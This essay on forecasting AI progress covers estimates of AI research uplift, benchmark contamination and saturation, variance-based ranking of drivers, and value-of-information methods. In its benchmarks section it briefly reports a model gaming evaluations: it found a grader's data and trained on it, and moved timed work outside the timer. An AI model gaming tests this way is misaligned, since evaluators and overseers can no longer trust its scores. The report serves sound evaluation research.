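AI can speed up work more than it raises the value of what gets done, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and the other ten on charts and dashboards that would have taken 115. The same output would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a fourfold speed-up. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as ten hours of ordinary work done without AI, the week produced 55 hours' worth of value, a gain of about 1.4 times.

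Anthropic's figure of 4 may have a similar explanation. The Mythos system card reports that technical staff estimated their productivity at about 4 times what it would be without AI, taking the geometric mean of their answers. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that Anthropic didn't publish the question. If the answer meant that AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything, Greenblatt would expect the Automated Coder milestone in about 1.3 years instead of 4. Greenblatt's own rough estimate was 1.55 times for research labour as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. Lifland and colleagues report that by August Greenblatt's private estimate for research labour had reached 1.7.

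| Estimate | Uplift | Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 times | Times tasks with and without AI | Too low: keen users and suitable tasks are missing |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times (value), 3 times (speed) | Asks technical workers | Probably too high, especially for speed |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 times | Asks technical staff | Probably too high; question unpublished |
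| Greenblatt, by August 2026 | 1.7 times | One expert's judgement of mixed evidence | Unknown; outsiders can't check it |

Some of the spread reflects real differences. Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model than METR's volunteers, and Greenblatt's figure covers all research, including parts where AI helps less than it does with coding. But METR's survey found a large gap between speed and value within a single group of people, so much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. For research labour at a leading company in spring 2026, a figure between 1.5 and 2 fits the evidence better than 4.

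We can't reliably infer how much AI has raised researchers' productivity from the overall pace of progress either, because estimates of how the two are related differ widely. Greenblatt's formula implies that AI would have to make researchers about 5.3 times as productive to double the pace. By Greenblatt's account, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8 times. Anthropic thinks it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would make researchers about 40 times as productive.

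### Why the share of code written by AI doesn't measure uplift

The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, which may be why companies quote it so often, but the same share can accompany either a speedup or a slowdown. Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI does 90% of that writing, which saves 10.8 hours. If instructing the AI and checking its code takes 3 hours, the week's work takes 32.2 hours and the engineer is 1.24 times as fast. If it takes 12 hours, the week's work takes 41.2 hours and the engineer is slightly slower than before.

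The share also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. An increase from 90% to 95% could accompany a small improvement or a huge one, and the share cannot rise above 100%.

The amount of code has no such ceiling, but it can overstate productivity gains. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality.

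Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead, using the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It asked AI models to estimate how long each contribution by 41 core developers would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when a developer contributed, that developer's work was estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% of days a year earlier. Outsiders can repeat this measurement every quarter without permission. But Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

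### What companies and embedded evaluators could add

Companies have much better data on uplift than outsiders do, but they have reasons to prefer one number over another. A high figure may impress investors, but one above a company's own safety threshold can create obligations. Anthropic's policy sets one such threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure might well be higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would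 have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecaster who read only the public one would probably have imagined a lower number.

METR could make the comparison because Anthropic let it read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

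For the November assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

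METR's access gave the public a conclusion without most of the evidence for it. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing, which they wouldn't from an ordinary company report.

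These arrangements are becoming more regular. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact confidential information.

Forecasters would benefit most from a series of assessments made in the same way, but METR has so far assessed only one company, once. Its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Assessing OpenAI by the same method could help decide between these explanations, and assessing Anthropic again in mid-2027 would show whether the acceleration had continued.

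The wording of a finding also has to stay the same when others report it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower. It covers well-specified tasks, on which AI tends to do best, and compares the recent pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

Companies could easily improve their disclosures without revealing training methods to competitors. Greenblatt wants them to publish the exact survey question, how long people spent on it, and senior researchers' own estimates of the uplift. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual engineers. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare the gains they predicted with the gains they later report.

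Legal filings are another source. Cotra notes that Anthropic's filing for its share offering said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company has to be more careful in such a filing than in a blog post, but that wording still doesn't give forecasters a number.

### Benchmarks that leak and benchmarks that run out

Forecasters also use tests of AI systems to gauge both AI progress and how much AI can contribute to research. One source of error is contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. If a model that would otherwise score 50% has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will get that fifth right plus half of the rest, for a score of 60%. If each new model has memorised more than the last, the scores will overstate progress.

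A model can also cheat during a test. According to the Mythos system card, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use in a forecasting task and trained its solution on them. In another task, which measured how much it could speed up a program, it moved the work to a part of the program outside the timer. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the best scores. Evaluators running a benchmark with less supervision might have counted such attempts as breakthroughs.

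Even when an AI agent passes a test without cheating, the result can overstate how useful its work is. METR (2025) gave an agent some of the real software tasks from its first experiment. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

Saturation is the opposite problem, in which a benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish between strong models. In the ECI's formula, a model's expected score depends on a(C − D), the scaled gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a score could be off by one percentage point in either direction. Scores from 49% to 51% cover a range of 0.08 in a(C − D), while scores from 97% to 99% cover a range of 1.12. The same marking error therefore makes the capability estimate 14 times less precise around 98% than around 50%.

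Anthropic can no longer use its own research tests to rule out dangerous abilities, because Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them. The company had reasoned that a model which failed the tests couldn't do much to speed up research. Most of the benchmarks in the company's capability index were also too easy for the model, so its score had wide error bars.

New and harder tests help, and keeping them private reduces contamination, but outsiders can't check a private test. Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which probably makes it a better measure of the company's models than any public index. But readers have to trust the company, or METR, that the scores are accurate.

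### Trading observability for relevance

The AI Futures Project had to choose between a well-measured signal and a more relevant one. In April 2026 it still regarded the time horizon as the best single piece of evidence about when Automated Coder would arrive, but in August it gave most weight to coding uplift and added revenue as a third method. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but they object that nobody knows what time horizon Automated Coder requires, or even whether any finite one would be enough. They also disagree with other forecasters about how sharply the time horizon will curve upwards as compute grows, and they expect this question to matter much less for uplift.

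The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2 times, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 times for Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only his estimate of the current uplift.

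| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.7 times | 4.8 | Summer 2028 |
| 2 times | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The first row is unlikely, because Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower limit and that figure describes older tools. But the difference between 1.7 and 4 times still moves the date by about ten months. The requirement matters much less, since raising it from 20 times to 32, as the group's full model does, adds only about three and a half months.

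The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's staff surveys, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, out of respect for colleagues who thought the doubling was slower.

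The group argues that a biased survey can still give the right growth rate if the bias stays constant, which is true if people always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. But the surveys have changed, so some of the apparent growth could come from asking different people different questions. METR notes that the surveys for the two models before Mythos had fewer than 20 respondents each. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that another in late 2025 covered 132 engineers, who estimated a 50% boost.

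The switch to uplift was still reasonable, even though the time horizon can be measured more precisely. Most of the error in uplift is in estimating its current value, which better surveys and embedded evaluators can improve. Much of the time horizon's error is in what it implies about Automated Coder, and more testing won't show how long a task an AI must complete before a company would rather lose its engineers than the AI.

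Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows what revenue a company will have when it reaches the milestone. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs for each method himself. Within three months METR's assessment had overtaken the group's forecasts, so the group made a large error even though it had chosen a more relevant signal.

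### Choosing drivers because data exist

The opposite mistake is to start with the available data and treat whatever they measure as a driver. A forecaster who did this would track data-centre construction, company spending and the share of code written by AI, because new figures for all three appear regularly. The list would leave out new training methods and the division of compute, which may account for more of the difference between forecasts over the next year.

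Moore and Shiskin's scoring shows how easily this can happen even to people trying to avoid it. They call economic significance the "sine qua non" of a good indicator, but they found it so hard to grade that every series on their list got either 75 or 50. At a weight of 20%, that difference changes the final score by only 5 points. Currency (how promptly the figures appear) and smoothness each have half that weight, but their scores ranged from almost 0 to 100, so each could change the total by up to 10 points, twice as much as economic significance could.

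Their method still worked because they considered only series they had already judged significant. But they admit that they left out or poorly represented some processes that might have been significant, because adequate monthly or quarterly data didn't exist. A forecaster can reduce that risk by judging leverage before looking for data, and by listing the drivers that have no usable signal. Forecasters can also use the list to decide what to ask companies and evaluators. For instance, an annual figure for the share of compute that goes to research would be more informative than another quarter of statistics on lines of code.

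## Ranking the candidates and keeping a few

After the three tests, a forecaster will probably still have more drivers than they can follow, and no driver will be the best on every test. Compute, for example, is easier to observe than new training methods, but it is less uncertain over the next year. To choose between the two, the forecaster needs to express the results of all three tests in one unit. The most useful unit is how much tracking a driver would narrow the forecast.

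### One measure for three tests

Suppose the outcome measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in three years. Let b be a driver's leverage, in index points per unit of the driver, and let s be the driver's standard deviation, which is roughly how far it typically ends up from its expected value. If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, and compute typically ends up 0.8 of a doubling from its expected value, then b × s is 4 points.

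The effects of several independent drivers partly cancel, because one may push the index up while another pushes it down. Their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) therefore add, rather than the standard deviations themselves. If effects are linear, so that each extra unit of a driver adds the same number of points, a driver contributes b²s² to the variance of the outcome. This term combines the tests of leverage (b) and uncertainty (s).

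Observability determines how much of this variance a forecaster can remove. Someone who learned the driver's exact value would remove all of it, but a real signal is the true value plus some error. Let t be the standard deviation of that error. The signal's own variance is then s² + t², and the share of it that comes from the driver is

r = s² / (s² + t²)

When a signal differs from what the forecaster expected, the best estimate of the driver moves a fraction r of the way towards the signal. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to speed up research 1.8 times, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a survey with a typical error of 0.6 gives 2.6. Then r is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31, so the estimate rises by 31% of the gap, to about 2.05. The survey also removes 31% of the driver's variance. In general, a signal removes b²s²r from the variance of the outcome. This is exact when the driver and the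 error both follow bell curves.

Because the three quantities multiply, a driver that scores zero on one test is not worth tracking, however well it does on the others. Moore and Shiskin's scoring system added its criteria together, so prompt figures could partly make up for a lack of economic significance. Uncertainty also counts twice, because r depends on s. If a signal's error is twice the driver's standard deviation, r is 0.2. Halving the driver's uncertainty while the error stays the same cuts the variance that the signal removes to about a fourteenth of what it was, because the signal is then almost entirely noise.

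Engineers use the same idea, called variance-based sensitivity analysis, to find which inputs make a model's output uncertain. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that learning the input exactly would remove, on average. For independent drivers with linear effects, this is b²s² divided by the total variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists several purposes for such an analysis, including the one relevant here, "factors prioritization", which means finding the input whose uncertainty is most worth reducing. Multiplying the index by r adapts it to someone who can't learn the input exactly.

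### Six candidates

The numbers in the table below are invented, though they roughly fit the evidence on leverage and observability. They are for a forecast of the ECI three years ahead.

| Driver | b × s (points) | Variance contributed | r | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | 8 | 64 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| New training methods | 6 | 36 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Compute | 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
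| Data | 3 | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Policy | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Robotics | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 129.25 | | 46.6 |

Training methods rank second on uncertainty and leverage alone, because they contribute more than twice as much variance as compute. Including observability moves compute above them. It also raises policy to a tie with data, because laws are public and nobody outside the companies knows much about their training data. Robotics stays last despite its excellent signals, because the ECI hardly depends on it.

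Tracking these drivers doesn't remove much of the uncertainty. The total variance of 129.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.4 points. The three best signals together remove 39.2 of that variance, which leaves a standard deviation of 9.5. The 80% range narrows from 29 points to 24, which is still more than a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. If the forecaster could learn the same three drivers exactly, the standard deviation would fall to 3.6. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from poor signals, not from the three drivers the forecaster left out.

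The ranking also depends on the length of the forecast, so someone who publishes forecasts for both 12 and 36 months needs a ranking for each. In the illustrative spending ranges, the high figure for total compute was 1.2 times the low one after 12 months and 2.2 times after 36. On a logarithmic scale, the 36-month range is more than four times as wide. If compute has a b × s of 4 points at 36 months, the narrower range alone would reduce this to less than 1 point at 12 months, and compute would drop to near the bottom of the list.

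All of this depends on inputs that forecasters mostly have to guess. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the AI Futures Project's simulation, acknowledges that only some of the model's parameter values have a basis in data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". An earlier website, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, includes an analysis of which parameters matter most but describes it as superficial. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models or test them with different assumptions.

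A forecaster can check which parts of a ranking would hold if the guesses behind it were wrong. Squaring makes errors in b × s larger. If the true value for research automation were 6.5 points instead of 8, its signal would be worth no more than the one for compute. If every b × s in the table could be 1.5 times too high or too low, the variance removed would range from 8.5 to 43 for research automation, 5.7 to 29 for compute, 3.2 to 16 for training methods, and 1.6 to 8.1 for both data and policy. Training methods could therefore lose third place to data or policy, and the order of the top two is close to a guess. But robotics, at 0.5 or less, would still be last, so the measure is better at identifying drivers to drop than at ordering the good ones.

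### Drivers that move together

The table treats the drivers as independent, which is unrealistic for the two that contribute the most variance. AI systems that speed up research may discover new training methods, and better training methods produce AI systems that are better at research. Suppose the two drivers have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always move together. This adds 2 × 0.5 × 8 × 6, or 48, to the total variance, raising it to 177.25 and the standard deviation to 13.3 points. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would publish a range that was too narrow, even before tracking any drivers.

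Learning about one driver now also tells the forecaster something about the other. In Iooss and Prieur's formula for two correlated inputs, learning the first one exactly removes (b₁s₁ + ρb₂s₂)², where ρ is the correlation. For research automation this is (8 + 0.5 × 6)², or 121, and for training methods it is (6 + 0.5 × 8)², or 100. These add up to 221, but the two drivers together contribute only 148, so the other 73 is overlap. A forecaster who already knew the exact state of research automation would remove only another 27 by learning about training methods.

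With realistic signals, the overlap is much smaller. The next table uses the same r values as before and assumes the errors in the two signals are independent.

| Signal | Variance removed if drivers are independent | Removed alone, with correlation | Added after the research automation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | 19.2 | 36.3 | – |
| New training methods | 7.2 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
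| Compute | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Training methods move back into second place. Their signal is poor, but it is now also evidence about research automation. The forecaster still has a lot to learn about research automation because the signal for it is poor too.

Two changes would reverse this. If the forecaster somehow learned the exact state of research automation, the signal for training methods would add only 4.3, far less than compute. The same happens if the two signals share a source, because a company that exaggerates how much AI helps its researchers may also exaggerate its latest training method. If the errors in the signals also have a correlation of 0.5, the second signal adds only 2.9, less than data or policy. A forecaster with two correlated drivers should therefore look for signals from different sources, such as an embedded evaluator for one and published research for the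 other.

The Shapley effect, which comes from a method for sharing the gains of a joint project, divides the overlap fairly by averaging the uncertainty a driver removes over every order in which someone could learn the drivers. Research automation removes 121 if learned first and 48 if learned second, so its share is 84.5. Training methods get 63.5, and the two shares add up to the 148 that both drivers remove together. This is a good way to explain where the uncertainty comes from, but Iooss and Prieur note that it doesn't precisely identify which input to learn about first. To build a list, it is simpler to choose the best signal, recalculate what each of the others would add, choose the best of those, and continue.

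Correlation can also put something on the list that isn't a driver. Iooss and Prieur give the example of an input that has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with one that does. If the correlation is ρ, learning the first input's value still removes a share ρ² of the outcome's variance, or a quarter when ρ is 0.5. The share of code written by AI could rank highly for this reason, although it is only a signal of research automation. Before calculating any variances, the forecaster should therefore check whether setting a factor by hand would change the outcome.

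The opposite error is to drop a driver that matters only in combination with another. In another of Iooss and Prieur's examples, the outcome depends on the product of two inputs, each of which averages zero. Learning only one input removes none of the variance from their product, but learning both removes all of it. A training method that helps only with far more compute could behave a little like this. Before dropping a driver with a low score, a forecaster should check whether it would matter more if a leading driver took an extreme value.

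### When the forecast is a probability

Variance suits a forecast of a number, but many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 45% chance of acceleration. For these, forecasters can use the value of information, which measures how much learning an answer should improve the forecast. The version that the Forecasting Research Institute uses assumes a yes-or-no question C, such as whether a driver will be "on", and a yes-or-no outcome U. The formula is

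VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probability p is from the old one, q. The formula averages this distance over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast, so the value of information includes the first two tests.

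The invented driver from earlier has a 40% chance of being on, with a 75% chance of acceleration if it is on and 25% if it is off. With natural logarithms, D is 0.186 if the driver is on and 0.086 if it is off, so the value of information is 0.4 × 0.186 + 0.6 × 0.086, or 0.126. The most valuable possible question, whether acceleration will happen, scores 0.688, so learning the driver's state is worth 18% as much. This percentage is easier to interpret than the raw score, and it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm.

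Measured by variance, learning the driver's state removes 24% of the uncertainty instead of 18%. The two figures correspond to different ways of scoring a forecast. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* that variance removed is the value of information for a forecaster scored by squared error, and Kullback–Leibler divergence is its value for a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

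The choice of importance measure can change a ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a forecast of the time until a critical event, which depends on two uncertain factors. The second factor is 19% more important than the first when judged by variance, but 11.5% less important under a score that evaluates the whole distribution instead of only its average. They recommend choosing the measure that matches how people will judge the forecast. A forecaster who publishes a median and an 80% range for the ECI shouldn't rely on variance alone to separate two drivers that are nearly tied.

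Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that there is no decision problem in which another simple measure, the average distance an answer would move the forecast, equals the value of the information to the person deciding. Measures based on variance and Kullback–Leibler divergence each equal that value in some decision problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. That assumption more than doubles the probability, but whether it is worth tracking also depends on how likely such AI is to arrive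 within the forecast period. If the chance is 20%, learning whether it arrives is worth about 5% of the maximum. If the chance is 2%, the figure is 0.4%.

### Asking people which questions would change their minds

The formula can rank questions only after someone has thought of them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts produce better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot.

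The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The team then selected a smaller set, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those questions. They also rated ten popular questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

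Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so a gap this large would appear about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among those with later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

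The comparison was fairly easy to win. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people often forecast popular questions because the subjects matter for their own sake, and that the websites weren't trying to find questions that inform other forecasts. But this makes the result more relevant to choosing drivers. A forecaster who starts from whatever everybody is discussing has the same problem as one who starts from whatever data exist.

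The rankings of individual questions are much weaker evidence than the overall result, because no difference between questions was statistically significant. The best-scoring question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or similar parts of public life. It scored 3.6% of the maximum value, but mostly because of one person, who thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening and would make extinction 100 times as likely. For every question, at least one person learned little or nothing from the answer. A group of forecasters should therefore look at each member's score before accepting an average.

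The one-minute ratings weren't a reliable filter either. The team had colleagues guess which 2030 questions experts would find informative, and the guesses were poor. A question the team picked at random from the bottom half, about AI buying goods and services on its own, came second when experts rated the 2030 questions. Only four or five experts rated each of those questions, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to delete a driver permanently after a quick first look.

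#### What carries over to AI progress

The study's outcome was extinction by 2100, which is very different from the speed of progress over three years. The scores were low because the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and because much could still happen in the 70 years after an event in 2030. A related study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found that at least half the participants had a question for 2030 that was 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). A driver whose state becomes known six months into a three-year forecast could easily be more informative than that.

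The rankings don't carry over either. For the superforecasters, whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040 was almost uninformative about extinction, with a score of 0.14%. It would be highly informative about the speed of progress, though partly because the two questions are nearly the same. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, argues for banning questions that share measurement criteria with the outcome. Without that rule, next year's ECI would score highest as a driver of the ECI.

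The scores also depend on people's guesses about how they would change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether their views would really change as they predict, or whether such conditional forecasts are accurate. Some participants at first gave contradictory answers. The researchers could run a first test by asking the same people for new forecasts once the answers to the 2030 questions are known.

Another problem with using the method for drivers is that participants didn't have to name causes. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that "How likely is U if C happens?" can be read as a question about what C would do if everything else stayed the same, or about what the world is probably like if C has happened. Most of their participants seemed to answer the second question. For example, strict new AI laws might reduce risk, but they might also be a sign that something alarming had happened, so a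 forecaster could reasonably become more worried on hearing of them.

A forecaster choosing drivers needs both answers. The first is the driver's leverage, and the second is how far the forecast should move when news arrives. If governments passed a law to slow AI research because companies had just automated most of it, the law's direct effect would lower the forecast, but the news as a whole might raise it. In the correlated example, learning the exact state of research automation reduces the variance by 121 when the forecaster counts everything it implies, but automation's own effect accounts for only 64 of that.

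A smaller version of the study would suit most forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues found their process very labour-intensive and recommend shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each. A forecasting team could ask five or six people with different views to name the events within three years that would most change their forecast of the ECI, then have everyone rate those events. The ratings should depend less on tiny probabilities than the study's did, because acceleration is much more likely than the superforecasters thought extinction was.

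### How many drivers to keep

In the example with independent drivers, each additional signal helps less than the one before it.

| Signals tracked | Standard deviation of the forecast (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| AI research automation | 10.5 |
| … and compute | 9.9 |
| … and new training methods | 9.5 |
| … and data | 9.3 |
| … and policy | 9.1 |
| … and robotics | 9.1 |

After the third driver, the forecaster would gain more by improving an existing signal than by adding a new one. Raising r for research automation from 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps through a better survey or a second assessment by METR, would remove another 12.8. The standard deviation with three drivers would then be 8.8 points, lower than with all six drivers and their original signals.

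Each extra driver also makes it harder to think about how the drivers combine. To learn how four yes-or-no questions interacted, McCaslin and colleagues had to ask about 16 scenarios, which was so demanding that they gave the task only to superforecasters. Six questions would have required 64 scenarios, and CFG's nine factors produced 512. Working through the combinations may be worthwhile when there are few of them. Two of the seven superforecasters who did so had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk since the main survey, but several months had passed and the exercise may not have been the reason.

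Three or four drivers therefore seem about right for a single forecaster. A larger team could follow more, particularly where the information is easy to get. In the example, policy and data remove the same amount of variance, but following a few important laws might take an hour a month, while estimating the quality of companies' secret training data could take weeks. If two drivers are nearly tied, the forecaster should keep the one that takes less work to track.

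In the example, data, policy and robotics contribute 13.25 to the variance whether or not the forecaster tracks them, so the published range has to account for them. The forecaster should reconsider the whole list once or twice a year, because a minor driver can become a major one. For instance, a proposal for a worldwide halt to AI research would greatly increase the uncertainty about policy if several governments began to support it.

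### How much weight each driver should get

The formulas imply different weights for the drivers on the short list. When a signal differs from what the forecaster expected, the forecast should move by b × r times the difference. On average, a signal with a larger b × s and a higher r will move the forecast further. In the example, with independent drivers, the typical movement is 4.4 points for research automation, 3.6 for compute, 2.7 for training methods, 1.9 each for data and policy, and 0.5 for robotics.

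Giving a poor signal too much weight can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the forecaster follows the three best drivers but takes every signal at face value, as though r were 1. The signal for research automation has an error about 1.5 times the driver's own standard deviation, so taking it at face value raises the variance from 64 to 149. For training methods, the variance rises from 36 to 144. Only the compute signal helps, reducing the variance from 16 to 4. The forecast's standard deviation becomes 17.6 points, compared with 11.4 for someone who used only the trend baseline.

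A forecaster who doesn't trust their estimates of r could move halfway towards every signal. With the same three drivers, this gives a standard deviation of 10.8 points, which is better than ignoring the signals but well above the 9.5 points that the correct weights give. A rough distinction between good and bad signals removes most of that difference. Moving three-quarters of the way towards the compute signal and one-quarter of the way towards the other two gives 9.5 points after rounding, the same as the correct weights.

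## Setting signals, thresholds and rules for updating

A forecaster who has chosen three or four drivers still has to decide what news about them would change the forecast. It is safer to decide before the news arrives, because impressions can change a lot in a short time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work) later than they had a year earlier, but opinion was already turning back before the video came out. Agents did improve between October and December, so Karpathy may have been right both times. But without a threshold written down in October, it's hard to tell how much of such a reversal is based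 on evidence rather than mood.

### From a driver to a signal

Each signal needs a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a source. In December 2026, a forecaster might write down the following three signals for AI research automation. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Quantity | Latest value | Threshold | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic | About 1.7 times | 2.5 times | December 2027 | A second METR assessment |
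| How much technical workers think AI raises the value of their work (median) | 1.4 to 2 times | 4 times | June 2027 | A repeat of METR's survey |
| Share of Codex developers' working days with over 24 hours' worth of output | 8% | 50% | Second quarter of 2027 | Epoch AI |

The latest value helps to set the threshold. The Codex share rose fourfold in a year, from 2% to 8%, and another fourfold rise would take it to 32%. Passing 30% would only confirm the trend, while passing 50% would suggest faster growth. The forecaster should also record the survey's exact question, since METR got different medians from different wordings. If METR never repeats the survey, the signal is void and should not be counted as missing the threshold.

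Companies' predictions are often too vague for forecasters to use as stated. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define Anthropic's "powerful AI" precisely enough to judge whether the prediction comes true, then works out what progress the prediction would require along the way. These intermediate steps are the most useful part for a forecaster, who can check them before the deadline and see early if the prediction is off track.

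Even carefully worded milestones can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* sets an easier and a harder milestone on each topic and checks them during the year with the help of AI models. The models rated one milestone, making a game from a one-paragraph prompt, as probably met because people were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The post's author suspected that the sellers had done much more than write one paragraph.

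The annual State of AI Report has published and graded its predictions for years. By its own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were partial hits, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts were neither right nor wrong, although all of them were meant to be falsifiable. A forecaster should decide beforehand how to score partial hits and what evidence would change a grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states what evidence would change each grade.

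### How likely the signal is under each projection

Intelligence analysts have a routine for testing signals, which they call indicators, before relying on them. In the handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson have analysts rate how likely each indicator would be in each scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely. An indicator is diagnostic if it is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others. For instance, troops may move to a border before either an invasion or an annual exercise, but field hospitals stocked with fresh blood are more diagnostic because they are much less likely in an exercise.

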